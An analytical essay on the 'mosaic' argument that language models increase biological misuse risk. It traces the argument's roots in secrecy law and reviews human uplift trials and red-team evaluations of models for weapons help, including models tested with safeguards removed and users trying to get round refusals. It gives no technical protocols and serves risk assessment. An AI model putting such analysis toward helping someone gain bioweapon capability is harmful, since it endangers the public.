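# The Aggregation (Mosaic) Argument That Language Models Raise the Risk of Biological Misuse

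## The argument and its origin in the law of official secrecy

The aggregation argument, also called the mosaic argument, is the claim that a large language model can make the deliberate misuse of biology more likely even if every fact it supplies is already public. A large language model is a computer program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that has learned from a very large amount of text to answer questions in ordinary language. Much of what it learned about biology came from papers, books and online discussions that anyone can read. The claim looks odd at first because a program that repeats a public fact reveals nothing secret, and anyone who wanted the fact could have looked it up.

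Proponents reply that a fact in a library is of little use to a person who cannot find it or cannot tell it from mistaken versions of it. A model can find the fact, separate it from the errors, and explain it to someone with no training. Whether this adds danger depends first on how much better people do with the model than without it.

Researchers call that difference uplift, meaning how much better a person performs with a model than the same person would without it. Because a person who has attempted a task is no longer new to it, experimenters compare two groups instead. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which the company, which makes Claude, had one group draft a plan with ordinary internet access and another with the internet and a model. Biodefence experts graded both. Uplift alone does not establish risk, because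 a large improvement from very poor to poor performance may add no danger, while a small one could matter a great deal at the step where most people fail.

### The mosaic theory

The reasoning is much older than language models. Intelligence officers have long assumed that harmless items of information can reveal something sensitive when combined, and American lawyers call this the mosaic theory. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stated it vividly in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War had sued, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted their international messages without warrants. They wanted the government to admit or deny the interception, but the Secretary of Defense refused. The plaintiffs argued that the mere fact of an interception could not be a state secret.

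The court called that argument naive. If a foreign government had exchanged messages with several of the plaintiffs, it could start to work out which circuits the NSA was watching by learning which plaintiffs the agency had overheard and which it had missed. Knowing whether the NSA had overheard any one plaintiff would reveal little, but the pattern would expose the agency's method. Judge Robb, writing for the court, compared intelligence work to building a mosaic, in which an analyst fits together thousands of "seemingly innocuous" pieces until they show how the unseen whole operates. He also quoted an earlier ruling that an item may look trivial to the uninformed but momentous to someone with a broad view of the scene.

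The rules for classifying documents contain the same idea. Section 1.7(e) of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows officials to classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that itself meets the standard for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal.

The FBI once ran a test called "Operation Mosaic", but the public knows almost nothing about it. *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, a D.C. Circuit decision, recounts that the bureau's director, William Webster, mentioned the test in a 1982 article. Webster was concerned that someone requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request government records, could combine an innocuous release with other releases or personal knowledge and so expose a sensitive source or investigation.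 Gradecki's *Operation Mosaic*, a 2016 records request, stated that the FBI had never published any details or results of the test. The bureau answered that it had no responsive documents. When another requester, Ryan Shapiro, sued over similar requests, the appeals court ruled in 2019 that the FBI had not adequately explained why files it had first listed as responsive were irrelevant or gone. Because the test's design and failure rate are not publicly known, it is weak evidence for anything beyond the possibility of the effect, including how often it occurs in practice.

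Agencies have relied heavily on the mosaic theory. David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of it in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* accepts the theory as "essentially valid" but criticizes how agencies used it, which they did more aggressively after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Pozen argued that they applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and invited abuse. In *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio interview from the same year, Pozen explained that one can claim almost any fact might become dangerous when combined with some other fact, and an opponent cannot show that it won't. The argument is therefore attractive to an agency with a poor case for withholding a record. Pozen's worst example was a decision that let the government close a whole category of deportation hearings to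 the press and public without considering what any individual hearing might reveal. At the time, Pozen knew of only one FOIA case in which the government had lost on a mosaic claim. The judge in that case had independently examined the supposed danger and found it too weak.

The civil-liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer separated two claims that these disputes confuse. In *The Mosaic Theory* (2010), he wrote that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact about the world, but becomes controversial when someone offers it as a reason to withhold information, silence a speaker or collect private data. The same fact can serve opposite sides. Government lawyers have used it to defend secrecy, while Justices Alito and Sotomayor, according to the legal website Just Security, have supported a version that considers how long the government monitors a person and how much it gathers. Jaffer's distinction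 also matters in the AI debate, because a person can agree that models assemble public facts in useful ways and still reject a particular restriction on them.

### What a compiler adds

The mosaic theory does not specify how much a compiler has to contribute before the whole is more sensitive than its parts. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, addressed that question for the US Department of Energy in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991). He defined a compilation as an orderly arrangement of existing materials gathered from many sources into one document, and distinguished three kinds.

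A bare compilation only collects and orders information. Quist's examples include a township map of land parcels drawn from public records and a table of road distances between cities, either of which a clerk could make. Quist would never classify a bare compilation, mainly because of what the department called its "keystone" principle, that nobody should be able to divide a secret completely into pieces that are all non-secret. If assembling unclassified pieces reveals a secret, an official made an earlier mistake, and the remedy is to classify the piece that gives the secret away. Classifying the assembled document does not help, since an adversary can collect the same pieces independently. It also costs money and makes classification markings less credible.

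Quist also made a weaker, arithmetical argument. If each Confidential item has a damage score of 1 and each unclassified item a score of 0, any number of unclassified items adds up to zero damage. This works only if damage is additive, so that D(a and b) = D(a) + D(b), but according to the mosaic theory D(a and b) is sometimes larger. Quist avoided the contradiction by setting aside "associations", cases in which one item becomes sensitive because of its connection with another, and allowing officials to classify those on separate grounds. Quist's disagreement with the Defense Department, which was more willing to classify compilations, was therefore partly about terminology.

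A compilation is different when producing it requires expertise. Quist called the expert's contribution substantive value added, and gave technical handbooks and scientific review articles as examples. A handbook editor picks the reliable figures out of a larger and messier supply, and someone writing a review comments on which results to believe. The compilation then contains the expert's judgment, which was not in the sources. Officials may classify the compilation if that judgment is secret in itself, or if the judgment and the older material become secret in combination. Expertise alone doesn't make a compilation sensitive, and most handbooks are harmless.

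The remaining case is a compilation that took a great deal of work but no expertise. Quist opposed classifying it, though there is a respectable argument for doing so. Governments sometimes classify scientific data that an adversary could produce unaided, simply to make the adversary spend the resources, and Quist mentions a Manhattan Project guideline that set the threshold at 15 person-years. Quist did not extend this practice to laborious compilations because they require only patience, not the scientific skill needed to produce such data. Under copyright and trade secret law, too, labour alone is mostly not enough for protection.

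All three kinds have counterparts in what a language model does. A list of links is a bare compilation. A model that resolves disagreements between sources by judging which are reliable, and explains the result at the user's level, does the handbook editor's job and adds substantive value. An answer that contains only what the user would have found in a free weekend only saves effort. By Quist's reasoning, only the reconciled explanation could be more sensitive than its sources, and only if the added judgment bears on something dangerous.

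But Quist wrote that a classification officer must always assume that whoever receives the information is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all related unclassified information. This is sensible if the adversary is a foreign weapons laboratory, which has its own clerks and experts. The argument about language models usually concerns novices, people with little or no training in the relevant biology, so Quist's assumption does not apply. A short list of the right links may be a real advance for a novice, and work that takes an expert a free weekend may take a novice closer to a year. The two kinds of compilation that Quist dismissed therefore regain some importance.

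Once the reader is a novice, every decent textbook and every patient teacher adds something too, so the concept no longer distinguishes the dangerous cases. Pozen's complaint about overbreadth then applies fully. To avoid it, proponents have to show what novices can do with a model and without one, and they can't learn that by inspecting the model's answers.

### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in hand, the aggregation argument runs as follows.

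1. Most of the information that a person would need for biological misuse is public, but it is scattered and contradictory.
2. Assembling it into usable guidance takes expertise that few malicious people have.
3. A language model does this work for them, and does it better than a search engine does.
4. Lack of such guidance is a real bottleneck, one of the things that actually stop people.

Therefore language models raise the risk of biological misuse.

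The third premise is a comparison, because the argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond that from tools people already have. Without this premise, the argument would be an objection to the internet in general. The fourth premise is at least as important but gets less attention. If would-be attackers fail because they lack materials, money or laboratory skill, better guidance will improve their plans, but they will still fail.

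The second and third premises are also in some tension. A person who lacks the expertise to reconcile conflicting sources also lacks the expertise to notice when a model has reconciled them wrongly, so the model has to be more reliable for a novice than for an expert who could catch its mistakes. The conclusion further assumes that somebody with bad intentions asks, and that safeguards, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its answers, are missing or fail. Even if all of this holds, the argument shows only that the risk increases, not whether the increase is large.

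### How developers and researchers first put it

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety report released with GPT-4 in March 2023, contains an early version of the argument. OpenAI had asked red teamers, who try to draw harmful output from a model, to examine GPT-4 for help with nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. The red teamers put the same questions to the model and to ordinary search engines, and found that research was faster with the model, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. OpenAI concluded that a "key risk driver" was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information, shortening users' research time and compiling the results in a form non-experts can understand.

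The measured result in that conclusion is a saving of time, which Quist would have dismissed. The phrase about non-experts suggests a further benefit, though it is unclear whether making a text easier to read adds substantive value or only puts the information in a more convenient form. Quist's qualified reader would gain nothing from the easier text, but OpenAI thought the information most useful to people without formal scientific training.

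The same document reports that answers were often too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could set an attacker back, and that longer answers contained more errors. OpenAI also stated that access to GPT-4 alone was insufficient for proliferation, because information is only one of several things needed, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), one expert said the model did not really seem to supply the scientific steps that come after obtaining materials.

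A few months later the Oxford researcher Jonas Sandbrink gave the argument a clearer mechanism in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). The paper distinguished language models, which may make existing capabilities available to more people, from specialised biological design tools, which may extend what skilled people can do. The aggregation argument concerns language models. Sandbrink wrote that a language model, unlike a search engine, can synthesise knowledge from many sources, tailor it to a non-expert, and point out variables that the user did not know to ask about. The last ability may be the most important, because search works best for people who already know what to ask, and novices often don't.

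Sandbrink's historical example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological weapons effort failed. One hypothesis is that it failed partly because its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, misunderstood an elementary point that a chatbot could have explained. This suggests that gaps in understanding can defeat even a trained person, which supports the fourth premise. But Sandbrink acknowledges that the effort also failed for other reasons, and a single case with several causes can't show that better guidance would have changed the outcome. Sandbrink also calls it an open question whether the models of 2023 taught such topics better than search engines, and describes the risks as still largely speculative. Even if a model provides no uplift, the article notes, more people may try if they come to believe that it makes the work feasible.

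By September 2025 Anthropic was presenting the argument in a form close to the premises above. It described the internet as "cluttered with contradictory and misleading information" and said that a sufficiently advanced model may act as a guide to what is reliable, which is almost exactly the role of Quist's handbook editor. In the same passage, the company makes two further claims, that a model may be a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge" and that it may be a research assistant that can process data on the spot. A model that supplies know-how found in no public source is no longer aggregating public facts, so evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

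The difference is sharper in an earlier statement by Anthropic's chief executive. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that certain steps in using biology to cause harm involve knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and that takes specialised expertise. He reported that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had found that models could fill in some of the harder steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He said a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years, unless developers put safeguards in place.

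Amodei's testimony was that some of the necessary knowledge is not within easy public reach, whereas the aggregation argument starts from roughly the premise that all of it is. Showing that a model repeats only what a search would find therefore rebuts the testimony but not the aggregation argument, whose proponents already accept that point. The distinction is blurred, because information missing from Google and textbooks may still be in a specialist journal, and finding it there is a form of aggregation. Amodei understandably described the findings only in very coarse terms, so outsiders could not tell from the testimony which kind of knowledge the models had supplied.

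### Where the analogy with secrecy law fails

The aggregation argument takes much of its vocabulary from secrecy law, but that law's remedies don't carry over. Quist's remedy for a revealing compilation was to go back and classify the piece that made it revealing, which works only if someone still controls that piece. Under section 1.1 of the 2009 executive order, officials can classify only information that the US government owns, produces, commissions or controls. The order lists weapons of mass destruction among the matters they may classify, but the relevant biology has been in journals and on library shelves for years, much of it written by people who never worked for the government, and nobody can withdraw it.

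The assembled pieces also yield something different in biology than in the secrecy cases. In *Halkin*, they could reveal a fact the government was hiding, the reach of the NSA's interceptions, and the FBI also worried about hidden facts. Once an analyst infers such a fact, the harm is largely done. Biological guidance provides know-how rather than a fact that someone concealed. Know-how comes in degrees, and written guidance can be correct but useless to its reader, partly because some of what a laboratory worker needs is tacit knowledge learned by practice.

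A proponent of the aggregation argument has more to prove than a government lawyer making a mosaic claim, because showing that the pieces fit together isn't enough. Pozen objected that nobody could check what an unknown adversary might do with an innocuous record. Researchers can test the aggregation argument, however, by giving one group of beginners a language model and another a search engine, and comparing how well they do. A company or legislator who relies on the argument without such a comparison is making an untested claim, much like the agencies Pozen criticised.

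The compiler is also different. In the classification office, a person prepared the document, and an official could read it before it left the building. A language model writes a new compilation for each user, so there is no finished document to review. Anyone who wants to control the compilation has to act on the model and decide in advance which public facts it should not combine. Classification officers never settled a much simpler version of this problem. Quist cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the list of all 500 is secret, but nobody could say how to treat a list of 23, or of 499. Explanations of biology, unlike silos, have no agreed unit to count, and how many would be too many depends on what the user already knows.

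## Does a model help more than a search engine?

Sceptics of the aggregation argument often attack its third premise, that a model assembles public facts better than a search engine does. They argue that if the internet already holds the same material, a model that repeats it adds little marginal risk. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) set out this objection at length in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan biological attacks, and concluded that the models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone.

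Studies of whether chatbots raise the risk of biological misuse need to compare them with search engines. One study asked small groups of students without scientific training to see how far they could get with chatbots, and concluded that the models would make very dangerous agents widely accessible. But every group had a chatbot, so nobody knows whether the students would have got just as far with a search engine.

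Some versions of the objection also skip the comparison. Peppin and colleagues quote a US commission on biotechnology, which said in January 2024 that language models do not significantly increase the risk because they provide no new information beyond what is on the internet. But people may still need help using public information. A country's tax rules are all public, and people still pay accountants, though this doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as an accountant. The way to settle whether a model helps is to compare people who use one with a control group that has only the internet. The control group can reach every public page that the other group can, so whatever its members fail to find, misread or wrongly believe lowers their score.

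### How small improvements could add up

Suppose a project needs 20 independent judgments, such as which of two conflicting sources to trust, and one wrong judgment ruins it. A person with a 90% chance of getting each one right has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right (0.90^20). If the chance for each is 97%, the chance of getting all 20 right is about 54% (0.97^20). A gain of seven percentage points on each judgment therefore makes a person about four and a half times as likely to get them all right.

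The numbers are invented, and the result depends mostly on the assumption that the judgments are independent. If all 20 depended on one underlying misunderstanding, a person would get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the same improvement would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 97%. A model's errors may well cluster like this, since one false belief can affect every answer that draws on it. The formula also treats the judgments as equally hard. If everyone fails at one of them 99 times in 100, with or without a model, better answers to the other 19 leave the chance of success below 1%. And it allows no second attempts, although people do notice mistakes and fix them. The calculation therefore explains how modest help might produce large uplift, but trials are needed to find out whether it does.

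### RAND's planning exercise

The RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, ran the earliest of the reviewed studies that had an internet-only comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams of three researchers play malicious groups in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had language model A, and a third had the internet and model B. RAND did not identify the models, which both dated from summer 2023. There were 12 main teams, four without a model and eight with one. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan, and none did any laboratory work.

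Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (no flaws), discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting, and then scored the plans again. RAND took the geometric mean of the biological score B and the operational score O, √(B × O), so that a high score on one could not make up for a very low score on the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while a plan with two 3s gets 3.

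| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, slightly worse than the 3.52 for plans written without one. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 64% of the time. No plan came near the satisfactory range, which began at 7.

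Mouton and colleagues estimated that twelve plans were only enough to detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have taken ten times as many. The four internet-only teams differed by as much as 1.33 points, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of half a point.

Refusals make the result even harder to interpret. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B answered more freely, but in small pieces that its users had to check. The exercise tested models with their safeguards on, so its results can't distinguish information the models lacked from information they refused to give. The users were also poor judges of the help they got. One team told RAND that it had got the information it needed from model B, and then received the lowest score of the 12.

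RAND also added three teams to the third scenario, all with a model. Two of them had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. These two teams were the closest to novices in the exercise, since RAND tried to put someone with biology experience in every main team. But no similar team worked without a model, so their scores can't be used to measure uplift.

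The remaining extra team was skilled with language models and had no background in biology or operations. It scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. RAND credited its biology score to "diligent reading and adept interpretation" of published papers, not to the model. However, only four experts graded this plan, and it did not go through the meeting, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would put it below the best main team. The result is still some evidence against the second premise, that assembling the public material takes expertise few people have, because this team assembled it without that expertise. But its members were professional researchers used to reading unfamiliar literature, which most people are not.

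RAND found no significant difference between the two sets of plans. It also inferred from the chat logs that language models "do not substantially increase the risks", because the troubling outputs mostly mirrored what was already online. But the aggregation argument is about combining information that is already public, so only the comparison of plans can count against it. Twelve plans are also too few to support RAND's claim that attack planning was beyond the models' capabilities, particularly since refusals affected some of the plans. RAND does acknowledge that its results could not disprove that a risk exists.

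Matthew Walsh (2024) made a related criticism in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that March. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, he pointed out, when it had tested only the writing of plans. He also objected that a single number hides why a plan failed, and that nobody can generalise from models without names. His statistical point, that the same gap could have been significant with more participants, is correct but does not help the aggregation argument here, because the gap favoured the teams without a model. (Walsh took the papers that the best team read to be about language models. RAND describes them as biology papers.)

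### OpenAI's trial

OpenAI published a larger trial in the same month as RAND's report. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks in a session of up to five hours, and the graders did not know who had used the model.

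On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the average score by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students. For completeness, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. None of these gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons because someone who makes many comparisons will find a few differences by chance. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy. Walsh reports that critics thought the correction was inappropriate. It protects against false alarms, and OpenAI itself wrote that missing a danger may be much worse in this field. But the gains were all under one point, whichever test is used. It seems most likely that the model gave experts a small but real improvement.

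The experts gained more than the students, even though the argument is mainly about novices. A difference in the models they used may partly explain this. OpenAI gave the experts a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals. The students were also older and better trained than OpenAI had intended.

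This trial had an advantage over RAND's because a company can lend experimenters its own unrestricted model, which an independent institute usually can't do. Walsh noted the drawback that people will suspect a conflict of interest when a company tests its own product.

### Larger gains with newer models

Anthropic reported much larger effects in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors, whom the company calls novices, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who had Opus 4. Both models had their safeguards removed. The company gives margins of 11 to 13 points on either side of these averages, so the control group's range overlaps with Sonnet 4's but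 not with Opus 4's.

Anthropic expressed the Opus 4 result as 2.53-fold uplift, the ratio of the two average scores. This ratio depends heavily on the baseline. The same 38-point gain from a starting score of 50% would be only 1.76-fold. Every participant, with or without a model, had at least one critical failure in their plan, meaning an error serious enough to make the plan fail.

In its September 2025 essay, Anthropic presented these results as an update to RAND's and attributed the change to better models. That explanation is plausible, but the trials also differed in safeguards, time limits, team sizes and grading. Anthropic's own series of trials provides better evidence for it. On Deloitte's rubric, uplift was 1.53-fold for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4.

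Few organisations have produced evidence of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, compared seven AI companies in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It listed a trial only for Anthropic and did not count OpenAI's from the year before. The trials also share graders. Staff of Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that Deloitte bought in April 2024, were among RAND's judges and also designed and graded OpenAI's tasks. If these experts are wrong about what makes a good plan, several of the results share the mistake.

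In February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues followed with an independent study of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. It used eight sets of problems done on a computer rather than in a laboratory ("in silico"). Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with several leading models. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each under one of these two conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

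The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Experts without models had scored 22.2%, with only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

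These are large effects, but the written and multiple-choice results come from ten people. Zhang and colleagues paid most of them by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but perhaps also little reason to keep trying without a model. Even with the best models of 2025, more than 80% of the novices' answers were wrong. When they said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time.

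### Synthesis, recall, speed or better writing

A higher score does not by itself show that a model selected and combined public facts. The model might instead have supplied a fact from its training that no search would have found, saved the user time, or written a fuller answer.

Better writing could explain part of the gain in OpenAI's trial. The company warned that its completeness scores might reflect the length of model-written answers, since people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. The same doubt applies to any trial in which experts grade a document, including Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues still found large gains on multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem.

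Speed is harder to rule out as an explanation for higher scores. OpenAI found no evidence that its participants worked faster with GPT-4, although its testers had reported saving hours the year before. In Anthropic's trials everyone had the same two days, so a person who read faster could cover more of the rubric and score higher without understanding the material any better. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the scores of participants without models stayed mostly flat over time while the others' improved, so more time alone would probably not have closed the gap.

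The most serious alternative explanation for their study's results is that the models recalled the answers rather than aggregating information. On many of the tests, a model working alone beat the novices who were using models, which suggests that the novices often did best when they passed on the model's answer. A correct answer to a single question does not show whether the model combined several public sources or had learned the fact.

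One of their tasks, a long design problem, comes closer to separating these explanations because the researchers gave every participant the key published paper at the start. The advantage of using models disappeared on this task, with average scores of 0.58 without them and 0.53 with them. Perhaps the models had helped mainly by finding the right source, and had little to add once everyone had it. That would support the part of the aggregation argument about finding and selecting, and count against the part about explaining. But the result is weak evidence, because the models did not receive the paper, some of them refused, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

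The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes the trial that best isolates the synthesis of information. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or biodefence, 16 hours to write out a long and difficult laboratory procedure that scientists had already published. Their task was therefore largely to collect the procedure's parts and make them fit together. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure. The 12 people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet. They averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol.

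An average of 4.3 failures in 18 means that participants passed about 76% of the checks. If they passed each check independently at that rate, as in the hypothetical calculation above, the chance of passing all 18 would be about 0.7%, compared with 0.03% for the earlier model. A flawless protocol would then be more than 20 times as likely with the newer model, but still very unlikely.

A cleaner experiment would give two groups of novices the same folder of papers and give one group a model that relies, as far as possible, on that folder. Any gain would then have to come from the model's selecting, reconciling and explaining the material. Anthropic's later exercises in 2026 did not take this approach. In June, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but this was an overall judgment, not a trial result. Anthropic's September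 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, worked on a defensive problem in agriculture. Graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Because every team had the model, the exercise shows how far it narrowed the gap between generalists and specialists, but not how much it added to a search engine.

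Anthropic's expert testing also suggests that a novice may not notice when a model has combined its sources wrongly. Several testers found Mythos Preview most helpful where they knew least, but one warned that this might be partly because people miss errors outside their own field. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried them forward. Trials with trained biologists may therefore overstate how good a novice's finished plan would be.

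## Does better guidance lead to success in the laboratory?

Peppin and colleagues note that access to information is only one part of the chain leading to harm, since someone must still physically make and release a biological agent. The fourth premise of the aggregation argument is that poor guidance is one of the things that stop people from succeeding in the laboratory. Critics answer that people fail mostly because they lack tacit knowledge, which laboratory workers learn through practice or from colleagues and which no document contains.

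### What written instructions leave out

In 2002 virologists at Stony Brook, New York, built a virus from materials that anyone could order, and published their method. Officials worried that others could now copy the work. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how laboratories acquire and pass on skills, reports in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) that the materials were fairly easy to buy, but that the team got stuck on one preparation until its members learned to judge, by sight and other senses, when it was ready. People without this skill have failed to repeat the experiment, even with free access to the materials and the written protocol.

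Published papers also leave out much that their authors could have written down. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014), in *Restricted Science*, point out that a paper's methods section is usually a short overview and seldom mentions how long a problem took to solve. For example, a 2010 article from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genetics research centre, has only two sentences on a difficulty that the team eventually overcame. In interviews, the scientists said that this step had failed routinely for two years and that the person responsible had wanted to give up. A model trained on the article but not the interviews would have only the two-sentence account.

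In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes, takes her main example from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed a biological weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory in Kazakhstan. She writes that the factory's staff could not produce the weapon until the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years. The whole effort took five years, and the result differed from the original design. Money was evidently not the main obstacle. The publisher's summary of her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes such programmes as rarely achieving the expected results "whatever the magnitude of investment".

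Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, found the same constraints in smaller programmes, including South Africa's and Aum Shinrikyo's, even though someone with smaller aims might need much less than a state factory that had to produce on an industrial scale. Secrecy made the constraints worse, because people who are hiding their work can't share knowledge freely.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence against the aggregation argument than it first appears, because the visiting scientists presumably answered questions and noticed mistakes, which is roughly what proponents expect a model to do. The dispute is therefore about how much of the visitors' expertise could have been put into words.

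### Which know-how a model could supply

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, separates tacit knowledge into bodily skill, expert judgment that someone could write down but usually hasn't, and knowledge that a group holds collectively.

Physical skill is the hardest of these for a model to supply. One Venter Institute scientist told Fye that he sat beside the team's expert, used the same materials and copied her movements as closely as he could, yet got only 20 successful results to her 2,000. He fell short even with a live demonstration, which conveys more than a chatbot's advice to be gentle. That procedure was unusually delicate, though, and Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn ordinary manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it.

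Language models have a much better chance of conveying unwritten tips. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models inferred know-how from records of experts' conversations. Novices who received this know-how gave better answers, and it was more useful than what the experts themselves had articulated. The experiment involved no laboratory work, and it needed a record of experts at work. In biology, models still seem weaker at this kind of know-how than at other tasks. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about laboratory procedures, found that models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at answering questions that depended on an expert's sense of the best approach.

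Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a team shares knowledge that no single member has, and that this knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's routines can also make it easier or harder to pass on skills. A model might stand in for an absent specialist, but it lacks experience of working with a particular team and its equipment. She criticises analysts who define tacit knowledge as a set of laboratory tips, because this definition makes the whole barrier look like something software can remove.

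Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment takes years to acquire but doubt that an attacker always needs it, because they think the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer biological systems. These figures show that basic skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of what a person can do alone, since most of those students had teachers and a working laboratory.

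### Models that outscore specialists

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the tacit-knowledge objection. They examined the case of a Norwegian extremist who taught himself to carry out complex chemical syntheses and build a bomb, and listed the elements of success that a model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models could already guide a motivated user.

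The bomb-maker shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher, but he was doing chemistry. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), a review of this literature, cites a study of Aum Shinrikyo which suggested that biological weapons take more hands-on knowledge than chemical ones, which a trained chemist may be able to make from documentation. The review also cites scholars who find tacit knowledge in every science. In the conversations with models, nobody had to carry out the instructions. The first three premises already predict accurate guidance, so finding it does little to establish the fourth.

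Test scores seem to offer harder evidence. In 2025 Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test that Zhang and colleagues later gave to novices. Its multiple-choice questions use images as well as text. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialties. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 56% and the earlier Mythos Preview 57%, against an expert average of 22.1%. If tacit knowledge matters most in troubleshooting, these results count against the view that models lack it.

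A beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice the fault, pick out the relevant details and describe them in technical language, all of which the writer of a test question has already done. The beginner also has to carry out the advice by hand. A model that scores 56% gets 44% of the questions wrong. Anthropic gives less weight to impressive test results because models tend to do less well in real use. It also acknowledges that it could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs in its evaluations would work.

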